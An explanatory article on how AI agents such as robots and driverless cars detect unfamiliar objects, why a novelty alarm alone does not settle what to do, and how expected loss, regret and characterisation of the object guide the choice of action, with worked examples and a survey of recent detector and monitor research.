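# How an AI agent should respond to objects it does not recognise: describing novelty, assessing risk and choosing an action

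## What is a novel object to an agent, and what does a detector report?

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, such as a warehouse robot, a driverless car or a program that books travel. Most agents learn from examples that engineers collected in advance, then encounter things that were not among those examples. Detecting such things is called novelty detection or, in much of the literature, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An OOD input is one unlike the model's training data. After detecting something new, an agent still has to decide what to do about it, and researchers have studied that decision far less.

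In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) explain the problem by imagining a robot that greets guests in a hotel lobby. The robot greets a guest by name if it has learned his face. When a guest it has never seen arrives, it should notice that he is new, welcome him, ask his name, and take pictures to learn his face so that it can greet him by name next time. A delivery worker may also be new to the robot, but he carries no luggage, and the robot has no reason to greet him or learn his face. If an unfamiliar dog comes in, the robot should fetch a member of staff.

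Liu and colleagues break the robot's work into steps. First, the robot has to detect that what it sees matches nothing it knows. It then judges whether the object is relevant to its task, since a greeting robot can ignore a new vase in the lobby. It characterises the object by describing it in terms it already has, such as "a person with luggage" or "something like a dog". It assesses risk, which depends on the setting. Taking a known guest for a stranger may get the hotel a bad review, while a comparable mistake by a driverless car can kill someone. It responds with a plan, which Liu and colleagues pair with the description. Finally, it learns, so that the same object is not new a second time. The steps can overlap and loop back, but they all start from the detector's output, which is only a number and, if the number is high enough, an alarm.

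### The closed-world assumption

Classical machine learning assumes that every class an agent meets in use was already present in training. This closed-world assumption can be written as Y(use) ⊆ Y(train), where Y(train) is the set of classes in the training data and Y(use) is the set the agent meets afterwards. In an open world, at least one class in Y(use) is missing from Y(train).

A classifier built on the assumption cannot answer "none of these". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that knows only cats and dogs, and so labels a fox as one or the other. The model's confidence does not reliably reveal the mistake. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) points out that current networks often make highly confident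 predictions on inputs far from anything in their training data.

Ordinary objects can be novel to an agent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads traffic signs. If the car was built for the European market, its makers did not plan for Chinese signs. A rare European sign may appear in so few training images that the car's model never learns it. The model may also miss a sign because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and those settings happened to work poorly for that sign.

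In the last two cases the designers know the sign and the car does not. Whether something is novel depends on what a particular agent knows at a particular time. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) informally describes novelty as "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in time". David stops being novel once the robot has learned his face. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), which deals with agents whose plans fail when the world changes, uses a stricter test, under which a thing is novel only if the agent cannot work out its behaviour by reasoning or from past experience. By that test, an oddly shaped chair is not novel to a robot that can infer that it is a chair. The stricter test is more useful for choosing actions, because an agent that can infer what a thing does can account for it when planning, even if it has never seen one before.

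An agent never has direct access to the world, and a detector has only the agent's observations to work from. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes novelty in the world, in the agent's observations and in its internal state. One of its examples is CartPole, a standard simulated task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the position and speed of the cart, and the angle of the pole and how fast that angle is changing, but not gravity. If gravity changes, the world is novel, but each observation taken alone may look ordinary, and the change shows only in how the pole moves from one instant to the next. A sensor fault produces strange observations even though the world has not changed.

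### Novelty, outliers and anomalies

A tiger is an absolute novelty to an agent that has never seen one, whatever else is in the picture. A deer in a crowded city street is what Liu and colleagues call a contextual novelty, or surprise. The agent has seen both deer and streets before, but the probability of a deer given a street, P(deer | street), is very low.

Neither is quite the same as an outlier, which is a data point far from the bulk of the data. A chief executive's salary is an outlier among the salaries of a company's employees, but there is nothing unknown about it. In Liu and colleagues' usage, an anomaly can be an outlier or an event that never repeats. Such an event may be technically new without giving the agent a new class worth learning.

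Familiar kinds of object can also look unfamiliar. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog in a raincoat, shown to a model trained on images of dogs sitting on grass. The right label is still "dog" and only the appearance has shifted (covariate shift). The fox is a semantic shift, because no available label is right. Usage in the field is loose. Boult and colleagues complain of inconsistent terms across thousands of papers, and Hodge and colleagues group outlier, novelty and anomaly detection under OOD detection because all of them bear on safety. The differences matter in practice for an agent, because a detector that compares objects with known classes may raise an alarm at the harmless dog in the raincoat but not at the deer, which looks like an ordinary deer.

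### From distance to alarm

Many detectors work by measuring distance. A neural network first turns the input x, say an image, into a list of numbers z, arranged so that images the network treats as similar get similar lists. For each known class c the detector stores the average list of its training examples, m(c). It then measures how far z lies from each average. The novelty score is the smallest of these distances:

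N(x) = min { d(x, 1), d(x, 2), …, d(x, k) }

where k is the number of known classes. In words, an object is as novel as its distance from the known class it most resembles. A common choice for d is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d(x, c) = (z − m(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m(c))

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much the training examples normally vary in each direction and how those variations go together. Dividing by it, in effect, means that a departure counts for little where the class varies a lot anyway and for much where it hardly varies. The detector raises an alarm when N(x) ≥ γ, the threshold.

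Suppose the greeting robot knows three guests, and a new face lies at distances 9, 11 and 14 from them. The face's score is the smallest distance, 9. With a threshold of 6, the robot correctly treats the face as new, but with a threshold of 10, it greets the stranger by the nearest guest's name. If John, one of the known guests, then comes back from the barber at distance 7 from his old pictures, the robot recognises him with the threshold of 10 but not with the threshold of 6. If the robot also meets strangers at distance 6.5, no threshold lets it both recognise John and treat them as new.

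Two rates describe this trade-off. The true-positive rate is the share of novel inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of familiar inputs that do. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduces one. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

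An installed detector, however, runs at one threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for detectors that watch learning agents, shows that a detector can rank inputs well and still be slow to cross its threshold. Hodge and colleagues accordingly advise engineers to write requirements as a maximum false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, in place of a wish for "a robust OOD detector". (Both rates count novelties; judging a monitor by the errors it catches is a separate test.)

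### How many alarms are real

Neither rate gives the probability that a particular alarm is real. That depends on how common novelty is. Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains something novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel scenes and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes the counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel scenes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
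| Familiar scenes | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All scenes | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, are real. In general, if π is the share of scenes that are novel, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is πT / (πT + (1 − π)F). Raising T to 100% would increase this share only to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be real with T unchanged, F would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%.

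People tend to overlook this, which is called the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes the same mistake in automated inspection of structures and in medical tests for rare diseases. It also affects software agents. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector catches 63.2% of an agent's failed runs at a 10% false-alarm rate. If 5% of runs failed, a quarter of its flags would be correct, and if 1% failed, 6% would be. On the test data, where 87% of runs failed, precision was around 97 to 99%, so the problem was almost invisible in the test results.

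The calculation treats every scene as independent, which is too pessimistic for an agent that watches the same object over many frames and can wait for a run of high scores. Waiting delays the alarm, though. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports that, in simulated control tasks, averaging the score over 20 steps instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay before an alarm from 2.2 steps to 6.2. Averaging also does not prevent false alarms on a familiar object that scores high in every frame.

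### How good detectors are now

On the easier image tests, the best detectors are close to perfect. Barkley and colleagues used a large pretrained vision model, DINOv3, unchanged, and scored images by their Mahalanobis distance from the average of all the familiar images, without using class labels. The mean AUROC over six pairings of small image collections was 0.991. On two harder collections, whose images lie closer to the 200 familiar classes, it fell to 0.865 and 0.908, and the smallest version of the model scored just 0.714 and 0.700. The average gap on these harder tests between this simple detector and a more elaborate one shrank from 0.093 with the small model to 0.005 with the large one. Most of the recent progress in these experiments therefore comes from better features rather than more elaborate scoring methods.

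Good general features do not work for every task. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million industrial images, detectors that use the vision-language model CLIP did poorly on a task involving almonds, chosen for its simplicity. Depending on what a novelty looks like, a detector can also miss one that a person would easily notice. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) compares ink marks that resemble the part of the image a classifier relies on with marks that do not. One nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of about 0.84 on the similar marks and 0.62 on the dissimilar ones.

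Published scores also deserve some suspicion because several common test methods inflate them. Researchers fit some detectors using examples of novel images, then test them on other images from the same collection. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested such detectors on a collection that had not been used for fitting. For one flexible fit, the AUROC dropped from 0.989 to 0.917 on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, and from 0.945 to 0.747 on the smaller CIFAR-100. The detector had largely learned to recognise the collection used for fitting. On CIFAR-100, a score with no fitting to novel images reached 0.808, so the extra fitting made detection worse. Researchers more often tune a single constant on a separate validation collection, which caused no such inflation.

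A change of scene can be worse. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, built deliberately plain detectors for surveillance video and got a mean AUROC of 0.704 on the scene that supplied the normal footage and 0.499, no better than chance, on other scenes. At a threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames, the detectors raised a median of about 32,000 false alarms an hour from a camera taking 36,000 frames an hour. More refined detectors might transfer better, but a score from the original scene is not evidence that they do.

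Mittag and colleagues found a similar effect in their own work. They compared fifteen detectors on agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), introducing faults a third of the way through each run. A common method compares scores before and after the fault, but scores tend to drift upward during a run even without a fault, and this drift inflates the detector's measured performance. Mittag and colleagues instead compared each score with the score at the same moment in a matching run without the fault. In a pilot that used the before-and-after comparison and one trained agent, telling the detector which action the agent had taken appeared to add 0.09 to the AUROC. With matching runs and ten trained agents per task, it added 0.010. Under the before-and-after comparison, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect a fault in runs that had none.

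Under the stricter method, the best detector still reached an AUROC of 0.958, with a false-positive rate of 12.8% when set to detect 95% of novel scenes. These results are strong for the field, but if one scene in 1,000 were novel, fewer than one in 100 of the detector's alarms at that setting would be correct.

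## Why does a novelty alarm not settle what to do?

If every novel object called for the same response, an alarm would be all an agent needed. Novel objects differ, though, and a short argument shows why an alarm usually leaves the choice of action open:

1. The best action depends on what the object may be, and on what each action would cost in each case.
2. A novelty score contains neither of these. It is only the distance from the object to the nearest known class.
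3. Two objects can therefore have the same score and call for different actions.
4. So no rule that uses the score alone can choose the best action every time.

The claim about the best action is ordinary decision theory. Let p(o) be the probability that the object is o, and L(a, o) the loss if the agent takes action a and the object is o. The expected loss of an action is the average of its losses, weighted by those probabilities:

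EL(a) = Σ p(o) × L(a, o)

The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. Some decision rules use the worst-case loss instead of the expected loss, but they also require a list of what the object might be and a loss for each action.

A novelty score can still be evidence of what an object is. If most objects that scored above 20 on a certain road had turned out to be litter, a score of 25 there would suggest litter. But the agent would need the record of past objects as well as the score, and it would have to get the losses from another source.

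Even an agent with a perfect novelty detector would know only that the object is new, not whether it is a bag or a child.

### An unknown object in the lane

Suppose a driverless car's detector raises an alarm at an object in its lane, which may be an empty bag, a concrete block or a child. The car can continue at its present speed, pass slowly or brake hard. The losses below are invented, in arbitrary units:

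| | Empty bag | Concrete block | Child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Pass slowly | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The figure for braking hard is the same in every column because the car stops before it reaches the object. The 10 accounts for the delay and the chance that another car hits the braking car from behind.

Now suppose the car meets such an object on three occasions, and the novelty score is 9 each time. On a windy day beside a landfill site, the car has good reason to think the object is a bag. Behind a lorry loaded with building materials, it is probably a block. Outside a school, the car cannot exclude a child. The expected losses are:

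| Place | Probability of bag, block, child | Continue | Pass slowly | Brake hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landfill | 0.995, 0.005, 0 | **0.25** | 1.005 | 10 |
| Lorry | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 45 | **1.9** | 10 |
| School | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 215 | 21.1 | **10** |

Each action is the best choice in one place and a clearly worse choice in the other two. If a car always braked hard at a score of 9, it would lose 9.75 more than necessary beside the landfill. If it always continued at that score, it would lose 205 more than necessary outside the school.

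A change in the losses can change the best action even if the probabilities stay the same. If a heavy lorry is following closely outside the school, the loss from braking hard might be 30 instead of 10. Passing slowly, with an expected loss of 21.1, would then be the best of the three options, although the object and the probabilities the car assigns to it have not changed.

The table also shows that the car can choose an action without identifying the object. If q is the probability that the object is a block and r is the probability that it is a child, continuing is best when 49q + 901r is below 1, braking hard is best when q + 99r is above 9, and passing slowly is best in between. If the car can rule out a block, it should slow down once the probability of a child exceeds 1 in 901 (about 0.11%) and brake hard once it exceeds 1 in 11 (about 9%). If it can rule out a child, it should slow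 down once the probability of a block exceeds 1 in 49 (about 2%), and it never has a reason to brake hard.

### Dissimilarity and regret

*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021), which the previous section drew on, makes the same separation, using one function for how much something differs from past experience and another for how much it matters. Dissimilarity is a non-negative number that measures how much two states of the world differ for the purposes of a task. As with the novelty score, a state is novel if its smallest dissimilarity from anything in the agent's experience exceeds a threshold.

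Regret is how much worse the agent's action turned out than the best action available:

R(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a*)

Here x is what the agent observed, a is the action it took, a* is the best action and ℓ is the loss. If the object in the lane is a block, continuing has a loss of 50 and the best action, passing slowly, has a loss of 2, so the regret of continuing is 48.

Researchers can use regret after the event to sort novelties into those that mattered and those that did not, but an agent facing an unfamiliar object has to estimate its regret in advance. Boult and colleagues point out that nobody can know the risk of an unknown state until it becomes known, and that even then an agent can only approximate its regret, because the best decision on limited information sometimes turns out badly.

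Boult and colleagues define novelty at three levels. They define world novelty by comparing complete states of the world, so only an observer with complete information could be sure of it. Observation novelty is based on comparing only what reaches the agent through its sensors. Agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match an observation to any state it knows, or assigns it to a state reserved for new things. An agent that confidently mislabels a child as a bag does not meet this last definition, because it has matched the observation to a state it knows.

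Combining the levels with regret gives a number of types, of which four matter most for choosing actions. The examples are again from the road:

| Type | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | The world or the observation is novel, but the agent does not register it | The car labels a child in an unfamiliar costume as a bag |
| Imperceptible | The world is novel, but the observation is not | A cardboard box looks like any empty box but is full of concrete |
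| Managed | The world is novel, but the agent's regret is close to zero | The car drives over an unfamiliar kind of bag |
| Nuisance | Regret based on the full world and regret based on the observation disagree strongly | The car hits the box of concrete, after the best choice anyone could have made from the camera image |

The types overlap. The box of concrete is an imperceptible novelty and a nuisance, and it is also an ignored novelty because the car does not register anything new about it. An alarm corresponds roughly to agent novelty, but regret can be high or zero with or without an alarm. An agent that ignores a novelty may hit it or come to no harm.

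Designers can build relevance into the dissimilarity function, so that the detector responds only to differences that matter to the task. Boult and colleagues allow this, but they warn designers to be careful about deciding beforehand what matters, because a novelty may affect the task in ways nobody predicted.

### Novelty that matters and novelty that does not

Boult and colleagues tested the distinction in CartPole, the simulated task of keeping a pole upright on a cart. Their agent looks one step ahead by simulating a push to the left and a push to the right, then chooses the one that should leave the pole closer to vertical. The simulations use standard conditions, including gravity of 9.8, a push of strength 10 and no sideways force on the cart. Boult and colleagues changed the conditions in the task itself but not in the agent's simulations.

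They measured dissimilarity by starting the standard world and the changed world from the same observed state, applying the same push in both, and averaging the squared difference between the resulting states. The dissimilarity grew as they moved the push strength away from its standard value and as they added a sideways force. A detector based on this measure would eventually raise an alarm at either change.

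But only the sideways force did much harm. The agent kept the pole up just as well when gravity, pole length or push strength changed, except at the extremes, where the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately knocked the pole past the permitted angle. With a sideways force, performance fell steadily as the force increased. This is because the agent only needs to know which of two pushes is better, and a moderate error about the strength of a push rarely changes the answer. A sideways force does change it, because a cart drifting to the right may need a push to the left.

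When the sideways force is greater than 10, it overpowers the agent's push and the pole falls whatever the agent does. The formula then gives the agent zero regret, because the best action fails too. Low regret can therefore accompany a bad outcome that no available action would have prevented. The test shows that a clearly detectable novelty can be harmless to an agent that never adapts to it, but CartPole is a very simple world with two actions, so the result can't be used to estimate how often this happens in a street or a warehouse.

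Some detectors respond to a robot's performance instead of the appearance of its surroundings. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, give the example of a drone whose flying does not depend on colour or lighting. Its detector should raise an alarm in a room with more obstacles but not in a repainted one. While training the drone's controller, their method also calculates an upper limit on the drone's average penalty in environments like those used for training. The penalty might reflect how close the drone comes to an obstacle. The drone then flies in new environments and measures its actual penalties. If these are too high to fit the limit, the detector reports a change that harms performance.

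In simulations and on real hardware, Farid and colleagues' method needed only a handful of trials, both for a drone and for a robot arm grasping unfamiliar objects. It does need those trials, because it measures how poorly the robot performed in them. The method can therefore show that a new building is harder to fly in, but it can't be used to decide whether a car should brake for an object in its lane, because the car would first have to hit a few such objects.

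### Novel inputs and wrong predictions

For an image classifier, a bad action is a wrong label. Engineers often add a runtime monitor, a component that checks a model's outputs during use and rejects unsafe ones. Many of these monitors work by detecting novelty. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that novelty is the wrong target. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs the model labels correctly. It argues that a monitor should reject inputs outside that scope, and that researchers should evaluate the monitor by the wrong predictions it rejects.

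The inputs a model handles correctly, its scope, may not match its training distribution. A network may correctly label a photograph that is much brighter than any it was trained on, and a novelty monitor would then discard a correct label. The network may also mislabel an ordinary photograph, and the monitor would miss the error. It is also unclear where the training distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found no clear point at which they became "out of distribution" as one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%.

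In their main experiment, they tested how safe a network would be with a perfect novelty detector. They took three image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and combined each with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained familiar images with changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained images altered to fool the network. With two networks, this made 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that never made a mistake.

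Even this detector missed some of the network's errors. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of them, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. On altered images it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct labels. Guérin and colleagues concluded that very good novelty detection can give a false impression of safety. They also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the test. Outside-the-Box, the monitor that caught the largest share of errors, did not stand out in the same way at catching novel images.

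The 7% probably understates the problem in ordinary use, because it comes from tests in which novel images were common. The CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 6.3% of familiar images. Given 100,000 images of which 100 were novel, a network with that error rate would make about 6,294 errors on the familiar images and 100 on the novel ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch only the 100 errors on novel images, or 1.6% of the total. Errors on novel objects may be more dangerous than errors on familiar ones, but showing this requires information about losses.

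Other work from the same period reached similar conclusions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared methods from several fields and found that none of the common ones beat softmax confidence across a range of realistic failures. Softmax confidence is a very simple baseline, the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports much the same for medical images, and concludes that a method's success at detecting novelty does not reliably predict how well it catches misclassifications.

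Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many scores do not measure novelty. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that separate them, and a detector using the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. The distance measured whether the dogs were unusual in the features this network had learned, and they were not. Larger models with more training data reduced such errors but did not remove them.

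Robots show the opposite problem, because they often succeed in situations they have never met. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) studied robots that had learned tasks such as stacking blocks and folding a rope by imitating demonstrations. The robots were tested with varied objects and starting positions. One detector based only on unfamiliar observations raised an alarm on 76% of the successful runs. Römer and colleagues' own system raises an alarm only if the observations have been unfamiliar for a while and the robot's proposed actions are also inconsistent with one another. It detected 91% of the failures and raised no alarm on 65% of the successes, an average of 78%. On the same measure, their novelty score alone averaged 67%, and their action-uncertainty score alone averaged 74%.

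When the error that matters is known, a monitor trained to predict it can do much better than one that detects novelty. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares such monitors on a system that finds people in photographs. Without a monitor, the system found 64.3% of the people. Three novelty monitors, each set to reject 5% of the images on which the system had missed nobody, raised this only to between 65.1% and 65.5% among the images they accepted. A monitor trained on examples of missed people raised it to 84.5%. But on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the trained monitor averaged 34.2%, against 32.8% for the best novelty monitor, and on sketches it did worse than two of the three. Learning from past failures helped most on images like those in which the failures had occurred, which is a serious limitation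 for an agent that has to deal with new things.

Recent results still leave a role for novelty detection. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a label only if it passes both a novelty test and a confidence test. Adding the novelty test helped noticeably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but only slightly when they were similar. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found that most of what novelty detectors measure is already present in the classifier's confidence. The exception is how unusual an image is for the class the network assigned it, measured after removing the main directions in which images vary. Combining this measure with confidence did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests. The gains were often small (0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC for two versions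 of one network) and were largest on natural changes in the images.

Guérin's group has also moved towards combining monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which Guérin co-wrote, repeats that novelty detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. But it treats novelty monitoring as a useful complement to checking whether the system is operating in the conditions its engineers designed it for and whether the model is behaving abnormally. The paper's example is a system that finds the runway while an aircraft is landing.

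Judging monitors by wrong predictions is an improvement, but it still does not settle the choice of action, because a wrong label does not always lead to a wrong action. If the car mistakes a concrete block for a fallen log, passing slowly may still be right. If it mistakes a child for a bag and continues, the regret is 990. Even after a monitor rejects the label "bag", the car still has an unknown object in its lane and the same three actions to choose from.

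### When an alarm is enough

The argument has an exception. If one action is acceptable whatever the object is, the agent can take that action at every alarm and does not need to know more. Stated exactly, there must be an action a such that, for every object o that could have raised the alarm,

L(a, o) − min L(a′, o) ≤ ε

where the minimum is over all available actions a′, and ε is the largest regret the designers will accept. It is not enough that every object has some acceptable response. The same response has to be acceptable for all of them.

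When the condition holds, the agent can ignore how likely each object is. Its regret is at most ε for every possible object, so its average regret is at most ε whatever the probabilities, and no other fixed action could reduce its expected loss by more than ε. When the condition fails, every action is unacceptable for at least one possible object, so the agent needs some reason to think it is not facing an object that makes its chosen action unacceptable.

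In the example of the lane, the regrets are:

| | Empty bag | Concrete block | Child | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 0 | 48 | 990 | 990 |
| Pass slowly | 1 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

If the designers accept a regret of 10, braking hard meets the condition and the alarm is enough to settle what to do. If they accept no more than 5, no action meets the condition. On a road where a child could not be present, the largest regret of passing slowly falls to 1, so the car could safely pass slowly at every alarm.

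"Every object that could have raised the alarm" includes familiar objects, because detectors raise false alarms. In the earlier calculation with one novel scene in 1,000, 4,995 of 5,090 alarms were false. If continuing would have caused no loss in those scenes, a car that braked hard at every alarm would lose 10 units at each false one, or 49,950 units over 100,000 scenes, for no benefit. A designer who accepts a regret of 10 in a single scene may not accept it in 4,995 scenes.

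They also include objects that nobody has thought of, so no designer can check them all one by one. Designers therefore have to justify a default response by the effects of the action itself. A software assistant that leaves an unfamiliar attachment unopened will usually do little harm whatever the attachment contains, as long as nobody urgently needs it. The table assumes a penalty of 10 for braking hard in every case, but how dependable stopping is varies with the road and the traffic.

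This objection is correct when its condition holds. The alarm is then enough, because the designers have already compared the losses and chosen the response, and the agent only has to trigger it.

### Acting well without an alarm

A different objection is that an agent may not need to detect novelty at all. *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a driverless car that has to cross a river just after the bridge has closed. The car has no concept of a car ferry. If a detour leads directly onto the ferry, the car can cross by following the road, without noticing anything new. If there is no detour and only a road sign suggesting the ferry, the car has to realise that it does not know what a ferry is and find out what ferries are for.

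The ferry example shows that an agent can sometimes act well without detecting novelty. This is compatible with the earlier argument that detection is not generally enough for acting well, but it counts against requiring detection as the first step in every response to novelty. The CartPole agent also did well without noticing that the push strength had changed, and many of the robots that Römer and colleagues studied completed their tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

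Goel and colleagues therefore classify novelties by their effect on the agent's plans. A prohibitive novelty is one the agent must understand before it can make any plan that reaches its goal. An obstructive novelty makes one of the agent's actions fail, which matters only if its plan includes that action. A beneficial novelty makes a shorter or more efficient plan possible. A nuisance novelty leaves an existing plan working and offers no better one (Boult and colleagues use "nuisance" differently). The ferry is prohibitive when there is only a sign, because the car has no other way across, but not when there is a detour, because the car can follow the road. The ferry is equally new to the car in both cases, so a detector that scored only the ferry would give it the same score.

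Since an agent may meet more novelties than it could ever investigate, Goel and colleagues suggest that an agent with a task to finish should explore a novelty mainly when the task is in trouble, or when there are very strong signs that something has changed. Waiting carries little risk in the Minecraft-like world where they tested their agent, because an agent that fails an attempt loses only some time. On a road, an agent that waits for signs of trouble may not get any until it collides with something.

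The car in the ferry example is also partly lucky. It gets across the river because the people who laid out the detour knew about the ferry. A car that does not notice the ferry would not notice its absence either, and would follow the road into the river if the detour ended at an empty slipway. Designers can safely let an agent overlook a change if someone has arranged the surroundings to make that safe, or if they have tested that kind of change and found it harmless, as with a drone that flies equally well in any light. Neither condition holds for a change that nobody anticipated.

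## What must the agent find out about the object?

When no single response is acceptable for everything an object might be, the agent has to find out more before it acts. It rarely needs to know what the object is called. For example, a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar animal has to detect whether the animal is in its path and which way it is walking, but doesn't need to identify the species.

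Finding out about the object is the step called characterisation. In Liu and colleagues' framework, SOLA (Self-initiated Open-world continual Learning and Adaptation), a relevance module judges the novelty's relevance, a characteriser describes the novelty, and an adaptor turns the description into a plan of action, which can include asking a person what the object is. The description may also record what the agent is unsure of.

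The result is a pair (c, r), where c is the characterisation and r is the response. Doing nothing counts as a response, as when the greeting robot ignores a delivery worker. If the agent cannot produce a useful characterisation, it defaults to a low-risk response. The pair can change as the agent sees more. For example, a car may slow down for a vague shape, see from closer up that the shape is walking, and stop to let it cross.

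Researchers who study learning use the word differently. In *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020), the main task is to sort unknown images into groups of similar ones, so that the system can learn each group as a new class. Images that form no good group can go into an "ignored set". A group number helps an agent recognise the same kind of object next time, but it doesn't indicate whether the agent should brake for that object.

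### Type, attributes and resemblance

Liu and colleagues suggest describing an object by its type, its attributes or its resemblance to something known. The type can be very broad. The greeting robot, for example, mainly needs to tell people from animals. For a car, the useful attributes are whether the object is moving and, if so, its speed and direction. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021), which presents an earlier version of the framework, also includes whether the object is on or off the road. Resemblance lets the agent reuse a response it already has. If the object looks like a pig, the car can respond as it would to a pig.

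Attributes are useful because an agent can often measure them without recognising the object. Suppose an unknown object starts to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide at 1.5 metres per second, and a car is 40 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second. The object will clear the lane in about 2.3 seconds and the car will arrive in 4, so the car need not stop if the object keeps moving. A rolling tyre probably will keep moving, but a child may turn back for a dropped toy. The car therefore also needs to know the object's type, at least well enough to tell a rolling object from one that can decide to turn back.

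### Working backwards from the responses

Liu and colleagues concede that characterisation sounds extremely challenging. An agent could go on describing an object's properties indefinitely. They propose starting instead with the agent's possible responses, which are few in most applications. A car, for example, can slow down, stop or swerve. Designers can list the responses and then build only the classifiers that the agent needs to choose among them.

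Liu and colleagues do not work the method out for a car, but a simple version might use four questions, which the car asks in order:

| Question | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the object in the car's path, or likely to enter it? | Ask the next question | Carry on |
| Would driving over it slowly do harm? | Ask the next question | Slow down |
| Is it moving, or could it start to move? | Stop | Ask the next question |
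| Is the neighbouring lane clear? | Swerve | Stop |

The car's response does not depend on the object's name, its colour or who dropped it. The answers are the same for a refrigerator and a tree trunk, and so is the response. The fourth question is not about the object.

The agent only needs to ask questions whose answers could change its best action, so the questions depend on which actions it can take. If the car could not swerve, designers could drop the last two questions, because the car would stop whatever the answers were. If the car could also sound its horn, they might add a question about whether the object can hear.

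"Never" has to include the cases in which the agent is unsure. Suppose the neighbouring lane is occupied and the car sees something flat under a sheet of plastic. It may be only an empty bag, or the plastic may cover a wooden crate or a person lying in the road. With invented losses, as before:

| | Empty bag | Wooden crate | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive over it slowly | 1 | 46 | 901 |
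| Stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The car should stop for either a crate or a person, but it still needs to distinguish them when it is unsure what the object is. Suppose it is 90% sure that the object is a bag. If the other possibility is a crate, driving over it slowly has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 46 = 5.5, and the car should drive on. If the other possibility is a person, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 901 = 91, and the car should stop. It should stop once the probability of a crate exceeds 20% or the probability of a person exceeds 1%. If a classifier outputs only "harmful" or "harmless", the car can't apply these separate thresholds. The designers would have to set a single threshold at 1% and make the car stop often when a crate is unlikely, or set it higher and sometimes let the car drive over people.

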